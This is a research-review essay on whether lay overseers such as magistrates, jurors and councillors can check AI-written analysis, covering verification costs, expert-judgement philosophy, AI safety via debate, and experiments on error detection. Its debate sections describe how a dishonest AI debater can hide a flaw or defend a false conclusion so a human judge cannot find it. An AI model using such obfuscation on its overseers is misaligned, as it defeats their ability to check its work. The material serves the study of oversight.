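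Checking only the doubtful outputs can reduce the time needed to catch each error. *The Checking Problem* (2026) advises firms to ask a vendor whether its system can identify its own likely errors and whether they can trace its citations, rather than how accurate it is. Suppose the system flags 10 outputs in every 100 as doubtful, and these contain 80% of the errors. The checker who catches half of the errors would then need only about six hours to catch one.

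But someone has to check whether the flags are reliable. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that as a model's errors become rarer, it becomes harder to measure how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. On a well-known test of 14,042 questions, this was already about 4.7 times harder than measuring accuracy. A developer might be able to run such a study, but a bench of magistrates couldn't. The flags also don't catch errors that the system is confident about.

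### The moral crumple zone

If nobody catches an error, the person who was supposed to catch it is an obvious target for blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The difference is that the human takes the damage, which protects the technology's reputation.

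One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of how much water was left, so the operators judged it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission identified systemic problems at the plant, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

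Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided the following year not to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was clearly at fault, but the company's plan depended on someone staying alert for hours while rarely having to intervene, which the research on attention suggests people do badly.

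Both cases involve paid operators, and Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Among lay overseers, the pattern probably fits councillors best. They can lose their seats over a flood they had no means of predicting, while the firm that supplied the model points out that the committee approved its report. Jurors in England, by contrast, give no reasons, and nobody can punish them for an honest verdict. A higher court can overturn a magistrate's decision, usually without any penalty for the magistrate.

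### Lay people are not there only to find errors

Green treats the overseer as an inspector, but Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list correcting errors as only one of several roles a person can have in an automated decision. A person can also act as a backstop when the system fails, give reasons for the result, protect the dignity of the people affected and be accountable for what happens. An overseer who never caught an error could still do some of these things.

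Courts are the best example. Hans and colleagues define legal legitimacy as public support for a legal institution, based on who decides, how they decide and what rules they apply. Lay participation can increase that support because community members help decide. It can also change the result. Lay magistrates in England and Wales tend to be more lenient than professional judges, mainly because they focus more on the individual offender. Even a perfectly accurate risk score wouldn't settle how lenient magistrates should be.

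A jury can go further and refuse to convict. In 1985 an English jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, although the judge's summing-up left him almost no defence in law. The facts were hardly in dispute and the jurors hadn't found an error in the prosecution's analysis, but many people think juries exist to reach verdicts like this one.

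Lord Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, makes a related case for human judges, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He says that judging depends partly on empathy and moral response, and that people will accept an unwelcome decision more readily from a human than from a machine. This is a prediction rather than an experimental finding, but it seems plausible. Defendants may well care that three local people listened to them before sending them to prison. Similarly, a town that votes to live with a flood risk has made its own choice, and that has value even if a hydrologist would have chosen better.

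If this is right, a lay check can be more than a formality even if it catches few errors, much as an election is more than a formality even though voters can't audit the budget.

### Can someone answer for facts they cannot assess?

How well this defence holds up depends on the lay overseer's purpose. Listening to a defendant with respect doesn't require any statistics. Bad analysis does more harm to moral judgement, because a magistrate who has the wrong risk of reoffending will weigh freedom against safety as if the defendant were more or less dangerous than they are. Hans and colleagues also list better fact-finding among the purposes of lay participation, so its defenders can't leave accuracy to others.

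Accountability can mean that people are able to punish a decision-maker. In this sense, a person can be accountable for facts they can't assess. Government ministers, for example, answer for the work of thousands of officials, most of which they couldn't do or check themselves. This makes some sense because a minister can replace people, commission a review or delay a decision.

A councillor has some of the same options. They couldn't have found the error in the rainfall model, but they could have asked who had checked it or postponed the vote until a hydrologist had read it. It is fair to blame them for doing neither. Blaming them for the rainfall figure would make them a moral crumple zone. It also wouldn't improve the next decision, because they would be no better at reading rainfall models afterwards.

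Accountability can also mean giving reasons, and here ignorance of the facts is a bigger problem. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, cites the 1936 US Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it. The court accepted that assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but said the official who decides must consider and appraise it. A magistrate whose only reason is the figure in the report has not appraised the evidence. The defendant can't argue with that reason either, unless someone else can explain how that figure was calculated.

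When the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said that judges should not probe how the official had reached the decision. This left the earlier ruling with a weakness that matters for lay oversight, because officials had to appraise the evidence but courts would mostly trust that they had.

So a lay overseer can be held responsible for the value judgement and for how carefully they sought advice, but somebody else has to be responsible for the facts. In a trial, that may be an expert witness, whom the other side can question. With an AI-written report, there may be nobody unless an official or consultant has taken responsibility for its contents.

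The legitimacy defence also requires honesty about who did what. If a council says that it took the flood estimate from a named hydrologist and decided only whether the town should accept the risk, residents know whom to question about each part. If it says instead that its members reviewed the report, residents may accept the decision because of a check that never really happened. This is Green's objection again, and Sumption's point makes it more serious, because if people trust a decision more when it comes from a human, they may do so whether or not that human understood it.

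A councillor who can't judge the rainfall figure still has to choose whose figure to believe. It is reasonable to hold them responsible for that choice if they have some way of making it well.

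## The view that lay people can judge experts indirectly

Suppose a council has two flood reports. The yearly chance of a flood is one in fifty in the first and one in ten in the second, and no councillor can follow the model behind either report. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-experts problem. In *Experts* (2001), he asked whether people can have good reasons to believe one expert over another while remaining novices.

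The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. Jurors do something similar when two eyewitnesses disagree. They didn't see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

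Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess their expertise (including credentials), signs of interests or bias, and track records.

### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of the five. Novices can judge a track record in a subject they don't know if the answers become easy to check later, as many do. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps predicting eclipses correctly, people who know no astronomy can infer that the astronomer knows something they don't.

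Checking predictions against outcomes works well for weather forecasts, because the weather arrives the next day, but badly for a one-in-fifty flood. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend within two years takes two years to check. AI companies replace their models every few months, so by the time the first results came in, the magistrates would be reading a much newer model's output. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than 5% of the time, someone would need to check 59 outputs in a row without finding a mistake, or 299 for an error rate below 1%. Few lay overseers will see that many outcomes from a single version.

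A quicker method is to test the new model on old cases, but its training data may include the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Some predictions clustered at complete certainty, which is consistent with the outcomes having leaked into the training data.

Goldman also allows lay people to count experts' good records in favor of the people they train. The equivalent for AI would be to trust a company's new model because its previous ones did well. That is reasonable only up to a point, because AI performance varies so much between tasks.

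### Interests and appraisals

Novices can often find out about an expert's interests fairly easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A councillor can ask who commissioned an AI-written report. The AI has no financial stake in the answer, but the person who wrote its instructions may want a particular one. A housebuilder could generate twenty flood assessments and submit only the most favourable, and the councillor could not tell from reading it that the others existed.

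Credentials are harder to use for judging AI. A degree means that established experts found the candidate's methods and knowledge sound, so Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. The nearest equivalents for AI are test scores and ratings, and other AI models often do the marking. Kim, Garg and colleagues checked such marking against known answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). The AI markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a marker marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, which makes an AI marker a poor guide to a system better than itself.

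### When agreement counts

A councillor who doubts one AI system's answer can easily ask another. Goldman's analysis shows how much the second opinion is worth. If expert Y agrees with an answer that expert X has already given, the agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

P(Y agrees | X is right) / P(Y agrees | X is wrong)

The top line is the chance that Y agrees if X is right, and the bottom line is the chance that Y agrees if X is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so both are 1 and the agreement adds nothing, however many followers there are. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y accepts 80% of X's claims whether or not they are true. It is useful only if Y would have been more likely to disagree had X been wrong, perhaps because Y ran a separate experiment or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning.

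Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about experts who aren't independent does not always hold. For example, a follower who chose a guru carefully from several candidates arguably adds some evidence.

AI models from different companies are less independent than they look. Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this overlap may be due to the questions, since certain wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably share mistakes too. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's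 Fingerprint*, the correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Overlapping training data is one likely cause.

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, then in 1,000 questions they will both be right 810 times and give the same wrong answer about three times, so about one in 244 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on questions the other also gets wrong, and that they pick the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions. They will both be right 850 times and agree on a wrong answer 30 times, so about one in 29 of their shared answers will be wrong. The second model's agreement then multiplies the odds that the first model's answer is right by about 3 instead of 27. The 60% comes from Kim and colleagues, but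 the share of errors that overlap is an assumption.

Disagreement is more useful. In the second case, it would flag 70 of the first model's 100 errors and only 50 of its 900 correct answers. A councillor could send those 120 questions to a specialist. The 30 errors that the models share would go undetected.

### Judging an argument without following it

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which a novice can't check, and exoteric ones, which a novice can. Most of the important statements are esoteric, but a novice may still learn something from how experts debate each other. If two hydrologists disagree, and one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification, because the novice is judging the experts' relative expertise rather than their claims about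 rainfall.

Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers may be another sign of expertise, but a much weaker one, because coached witnesses can give them too. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, considers demeanour especially untrustworthy where people pay a high price for it, as in adversarial trials. AI systems can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not the reply is good, so a councillor watching two of them argue may never see an objection go unanswered.

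*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical that this approach will reliably lead novices to better justified judgements. Goldman himself thinks novices can sometimes establish that somebody is an expert, but often have little evidence. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's past predictions.

### How debate narrows an argument

Another approach is to change the rules of the argument so that it ends with a claim lay people can judge for themselves. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed doing this to train AI systems whose work people can't judge directly. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, the systems can answer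 questions without a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about the number of primes below some limit, and the same method works for a flood report. Suppose the report covers 1,024 properties. An AI system called Alice estimates the total damage at £5 million, and another system, Bob, disputes this. The councillor judging them has no time to check every entry against the surveyors' records.

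1. Alice splits the list in half and gives a total for each part, say £2.8 million and £2.2 million. The councillor checks that these add up to £5 million.
2. Bob picks the half that is wrong. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be.
3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob picks again.
4. After ten splits, only one property is left. Alice's figure for it is £90,000. The councillor looks up the surveyor's record and finds £9,000, so Bob wins.

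If Alice's figures were all right, Bob could only lead the councillor to a correct entry, and would lose. The councillor does ten additions and looks up one record. A list of a million properties would need only twenty splits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a very large class of problems, the number of points in a debate that the judge must inspect likewise grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

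Debate also gives each system a reason to mention what the other left out. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice recommending a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommending Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller may not have thought of either. In a debate about the flood wall, Bob could win by mentioning the new housing estate.

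The councillor has to be able to trust the surveyor's record, because the method fails if the final evidence can be faked. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with evidence that nobody could fake. The judge, a program, had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing them, it was right 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar could change its answer along the way.

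Many disputes don't end with something a lay judge can check directly, such as a pixel or a record. Irving and colleagues also consider a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, where the last disputed step might contain terms that the judge has never seen. They left experiments to determine whether people can judge such steps. Results for human judges so far include a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

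The judge also has to make the final check, not just listen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave AI judges programming and logic problems with a proposed answer. In three of five pairings of models, the judge was more accurate when it heard from a critic as well as the system that had proposed the answer. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised the critic's objections as testimony instead of checking them. If lay people behave in the same way, a debate will help them much less when they use it to decide which side seems more expert, as Goldman suggests, than when they use it to check the claims themselves.

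### More than a certificate can show

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. It contains NP, where every "yes" has a certificate, and most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger.

One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A strong first move doesn't settle this, because the move has to work against every possible reply. But if two perfect players play the game out, a beginner can count the score and see who won. Irving and colleagues prove that a debate between perfect players lets a judge decide any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge could only check answers to NP problems without the debate.

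The proof assumes ideal play, in which both debaters always find the best possible statement, no matter how much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because no real AI system could do this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, relaxed the assumption by designing debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's reasoning is short.

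### Flaws that neither side can find

If Bob knows that Alice's argument is wrong but can't find the mistake, he can't lead the judge to it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this as the obfuscated arguments problem. One of its examples is the product of two enormous primes, which is too large to factor, although a quick test can show that it has factors.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that the number has no factors. She divides the places where the smaller factor could be into ten ranges and states that each range is empty. Exactly one of these statements is false. Bob knows this but has to guess which one, so he has a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten more. After three rounds, the chance that Bob's range still contains the factor is one in 1,000.

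Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the argument looks so odd. They were more worried by debates about physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could hide a flaw in an argument about any of the problems they were studying.

They also describe how a debater can defend a false conclusion. The debater picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true, then asserts both the claim and that it implies the conclusion. In formal logic, exactly one of these two statements must be false. The debater defends each of them in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, of which one is false and even the debater doesn't know which.

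A councillor who checked 20 of those statements at random would have about a 2% chance of finding the false one. All 20 would pass in a sound argument of the same length, so the two arguments would nearly always look the same. Bob can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic could also say about the sound argument. If the councillor accepts long arguments, false ones will get through, but rejecting them all would raise the false alarm rate.

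An honest expert may have no better way to explain the problem. A hydrologist might distrust a model because similar ones have failed before, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a councillor could check.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have realistic limits, debate's guarantee covers only the class MA instead of PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a checker that can also use random numbers, so debate loses most of its theoretical advantage over a certificate.

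### Making the other side find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the argument into smaller statements, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a statement and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this process with the chosen statement, and the judge checks the last one directly. Alice scores by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

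In the example with the factors, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and give each statement a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably pick a range where Bob's estimate is badly wrong, and she will score almost nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that work against a dishonest Alice in this way, using not much more computing power than she does.

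But Bob can also give low estimates for the statements in a sound argument. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some reasonably small number ρ.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on ten steps all being right, a 10% doubt about each could be enough to overturn it, so ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for useful training grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that factor is about 1,000 for the drug studies and 100,000 for the ten steps.

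A flood estimate supported separately by river gauges, old flood marks and insurance claims would therefore suit this kind of debate better than one that depends on a long chain of modelling steps. If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false alarms as the safer kind of error. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them, so the researchers suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for those parts.

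The guarantee also requires an honest Alice to know the right answers to her own smaller statements. Bob must have the same knowledge as Alice and similar computing power, because a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't answer. The guarantee holds only on average across many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. It could also fail if human judges share a systematic bias. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

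Barnes welcomes the mathematics but doesn't think it solves the original examples. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might contain a hidden flaw. Recognising the sound arguments among them is harder, and the new method lets a judge do this only for stable arguments.

Nobody knows how common stable arguments are. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) prove that such arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But they also ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence can tell if the pieces are independent. A councillor with matching flood estimates from three AI companies would find it hard to tell.

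## Do non-specialists notice errors in AI analysis?

The experiment closest to a councillor reading an AI-written report used marketing and sales staff. For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten of them online in the US and UK. All had degrees and worked with marketing data at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. An AI model had answered eight business questions using 27 weeks of sales figures for a fictional television company. Participants read plain-English accounts of its methods and results, each containing at least one flaw.

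Virk and Liu tried hard to make participants alert to errors. A highlighted note with each task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the best three earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

The ten marketers still missed serious flaws. One task asked for the best price between $800 and $1,200, and five of the ten noticed that the AI had tried only $1,000. Another asked why sales jumped on certain dates, and most didn't object that the AI had ignored holidays. When the AI worked out how to maximise sales, it never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and nobody questioned that. Each of the ten also missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning flaws that would lead directly to an unsound decision.

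People don't need to know data science to think of Christmas. Technical language also didn't stop participants completely, since 72% of the flaws they found involved technical content. Virk and Liu conclude that the hard part is applying what one already knows in an unfamiliar technical setting. If so, a councillor who knows about the new housing estate may not think of it while reading about rainfall models. Participants were also better at objecting to what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out.

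In a second survey, 18 similar people read new AI answers set out in numbered steps, and nine of them also saw two alternatives beside each step. Four of those nine noticed the untested prices, compared with eight of the nine who saw only the steps. The groups were too small to prove much, since even the gap between eight in nine and the original five in ten would arise by chance about one time in seven. The alternatives seemed to help on four tasks and hinder on three others, where participants may have found them too technical.

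Every analysis was flawed, so the study can't show whether these reviewers would also have found fault with sound work. At least one would have, because a manager complained that the AI should have kept more data for testing its model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

### Errors on the page and errors in the method

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 US residents from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. On each screen, they judged whether one figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the mistakes. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had wrong figures.

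Participants caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counts as an emission, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure; seeing why it was correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

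The non-specialists also spent almost as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55), so they don't seem to have stopped to reread errors as a specialist would. A councillor would probably notice if the flood report gave the river's peak as 1.2 metres and the attached records gave 2.1. The councillor would probably be less likely to notice that a projection was wrongly based on average rainfall, because that error is more like the figures that broke the rules.

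Most people can check statements well when the answer is in front of them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 US members of the public to check 15 statements about three popular science articles, 30% of them wrong. A typical wrong statement placed a Scottish study in Canada. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a second AI's explanation of whether the statement was correct.

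All three groups judged more than 80% of the statements correctly, and the differences in overall accuracy could have been due to chance. Those with the AI explanation were the fastest, at 25 seconds per statement compared with 46 for those with the full article. But they accepted 86.5% of the statements, when only 70% were true, and they missed far more of the wrong ones than the other groups did. The extra misses were concentrated in lists and summaries, where checking meant combining several parts of the article. Those with the AI explanation also placed more trust in the AI that had written the statements.

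So a councillor who asks a chatbot whether a report's claims hold up may save time but catch fewer errors than one who reads the relevant paragraphs. This was the simplest form of checking, though, because nobody had to judge whether the Scottish researchers' method was sensible.

### What effort and suspicion change

When participants rejected a figure from the AI, Beck and colleagues made half of them type in the right one. Those who had to do this extra work corrected fewer AI errors, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias. However, they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

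In signal detection terms, the extra work raised people's threshold for objecting but hardly changed how well they could tell correct analysis from incorrect analysis. A council that required written reasons for rejecting a report would probably reject fewer reports, both good and bad. That might be an improvement if most of its reports are sound.

About 1,200 of the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues regard scepticism as an advantage, but four of the seven scored figures in their experiment were wrong. With an AI that is wrong one time in twenty, the same scepticism could lower accuracy, because there would be far more correct figures to reject by mistake.

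Half of the participants could earn a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the top tenth, but they did not do clearly better than the rest. Perhaps the bonus was too small. Beck and colleagues suspect that most people were already trying and that the difficult tables were too hard for them.

### Advice on health and law

People who ask an AI about a rash or an eviction usually have no source document to compare the answer with. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded answers that GPT-3, an early language model, had written to real patients' questions. In one experiment, 96 members of the public then judged ten answers each, without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them.

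Participants called 95% of GPT-3's accurate answers valid, and 87% of the answers that physicians had rated inaccurate. They rejected only 13% of the inaccurate answers, compared with 19% of the answers by real doctors. That difference could be chance, but participants did find the AI's answers easier to understand. The inaccurate group included some answers that the physicians had doubted but not called wrong, so 13% may understate how well people notice plain mistakes. GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but their fluency doesn't make the remaining ones any easier to find.

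Studies of legal advice have measured error detection less directly. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people were more willing to act on advice from an AI than from lawyers when they didn't know which was which. The AI's advice used more complex language than the lawyers' did, so readability can't fully explain this result. Nor does willingness to act show that people missed errors, because the AI's advice may have been good.

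*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often build mistaken ideas about the law into their questions, which makes the AI more likely to err, and that they are also the people least able to notice when it does. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it covers an effect of users' own mistakes that most of the experiments leave out. If the argument is right, the AI's accuracy depends partly on who is asking, and a system that did well in tests written by lawyers could do worse for a councillor.

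### Would the checking have helped?

Lack of knowledge can't explain every missed error. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but simple addition shows that the total would then be $1.20.

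In the first experiment, 238 people in a university laboratory could consult an AI assistant that was secretly set to give the tempting wrong answer about half the time. Those who consulted it followed 80% of its wrong answers and 93% of its right ones. Across the puzzles it got right and those it got wrong, people with access to the assistant answered about 51% correctly. Copying every answer would have scored about 50%, so their own judgement added almost nothing. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working without AI.

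Studies that report both detection and false alarms allow a comparison with the break-even ratio, p/(1 − p), which a checker has to beat to do better than accepting everything. Irons and colleagues give the share of statements that each group accepted and the share it judged correctly. Both shares include the true statements that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong statements:

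accuracy − acceptance = 0.3h − 0.3(1 − h) = 0.3(2h − 1)

For the group with the full article, the difference is 0.857 − 0.715 = 0.142, which gives a detection rate h of about 74% and therefore a false alarm rate of about 9%.

The table's figures for Beck and colleagues are a rougher estimate, based on the assumption that the four wrong figures among the scored tables were a mistyped digit, a wrong year, a wrong category and a broken rule.

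| Experiment | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Ratio | Checking helps only if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues, AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 21 | 95% of the time |
| Irons and colleagues, full article | 74% | 9% | 8 | 89% |
| Irons and colleagues, three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 5 | 84% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20% | 7% | 2.8 | 73% |
| Shekar and colleagues | 13% | 5% | 2.6 | 72% |
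| Beck and colleagues (estimate) | 67% | 33% | 2 | 67% |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment, no time limit | 25% | 20% | 1.3 | 56% |

Every group had a ratio above 1, so participants could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent. At the error rates in the experiments, their judgments were often more accurate than accepting every answer would have been. Beck and colleagues' participants judged about 67% of the figures correctly, while accepting them all would have scored 43%. But if the AI had been right nine times out of ten, all but one of these groups would have done better by accepting every answer.

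The exception is the group with AI explanations. It caught fewer errors than the other two groups in its experiment, but it had the best net result because it almost never rejected a true statement. With 1,000 statements from a 95% accurate AI, this group would correct 20 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject 18 true statements. The group with the full article would correct 37 errors and wrongly reject 87 true statements. The explanation group's net gain of two correct answers would disappear if its actual false alarm rate were 2.2% instead of 1.9%. Part of the gain came from the second AI, whose explanations sometimes pointed out that a statement was wrong.

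The limits in the last column are probably generous, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't always lead to the right one, and people may be less alert when errors are rarer than in these experiments.

### No special deference to machines

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence they were shown. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, which seems to contradict the idea that people defer to machines.

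This is good evidence against one popular explanation, that people find it uniquely hard to reject what a computer tells them. The samples were large, and the researchers had predicted the opposite result. The first two experiments also gave ordinary citizens a role that citizens can hold in real life, so they are closer to lay oversight than most of this research is.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments tested for automation bias by checking whether people followed an algorithm more than an expert, but this comparison doesn't measure how often people notice errors. If both advisers gave the same mistaken prediction, the difference would be zero whether 80% of people followed each adviser or only 10% did, although the detection rate would be 20% in the first case and 90% in the second. The test would also have missed people who gave too much weight to both advisers.

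Other experiments also suggest that the label matters less than the text. When Shekar and colleagues told people that medical answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, the label had little effect on most ratings, though people trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The preference for AI in *Objection Overruled!* appeared when people didn't know the source. Printing "written by AI" on a flood report may therefore do little to help councillors find its mistakes. A councillor who can't check an AI's flood model probably couldn't check a consultant's either, but could call the consultant in to answer questions.

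In the second Dutch experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that relied partly on nationality to decide whom to suspect of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If they are right, people can learn to look for a kind of error after its consequences have been in the news.

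### When people know about the errors

A lay overseer might not need to find errors personally if someone else supplied the AI's track record. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such a record. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them, then summarized the results. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each correct diagram.

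People who had seen the tool fail once in ten tries bid 27 cents on average for a turn with it, those who had seen three failures bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. So they relied only a little less on a worse tool. Going by the record alone, a turn was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents, while bids fell by only 6. Bidding below these values makes some sense, since participants had to write the instructions themselves and might have doubted their own skill.

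The researchers had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, as they might with a human assistant. They found no clear difference.

All of this concerns errors that someone had already pointed out. A council could learn from a published error rate in the same way, though it would probably adjust too little. But only someone who knew the right answers could have calculated that rate.

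### Are online participants like people deciding real cases?

None of these experiments tested magistrates, jurors or councillors. Most used people who do short online tasks for pay, and Beck and colleagues' participants had typically completed more than 500 such tasks. These workers have a reason to hurry, and their mistakes in an experiment can't send anyone to prison, as a magistrate's or juror's can.

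Of the studies reviewed in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no reason to check properly.

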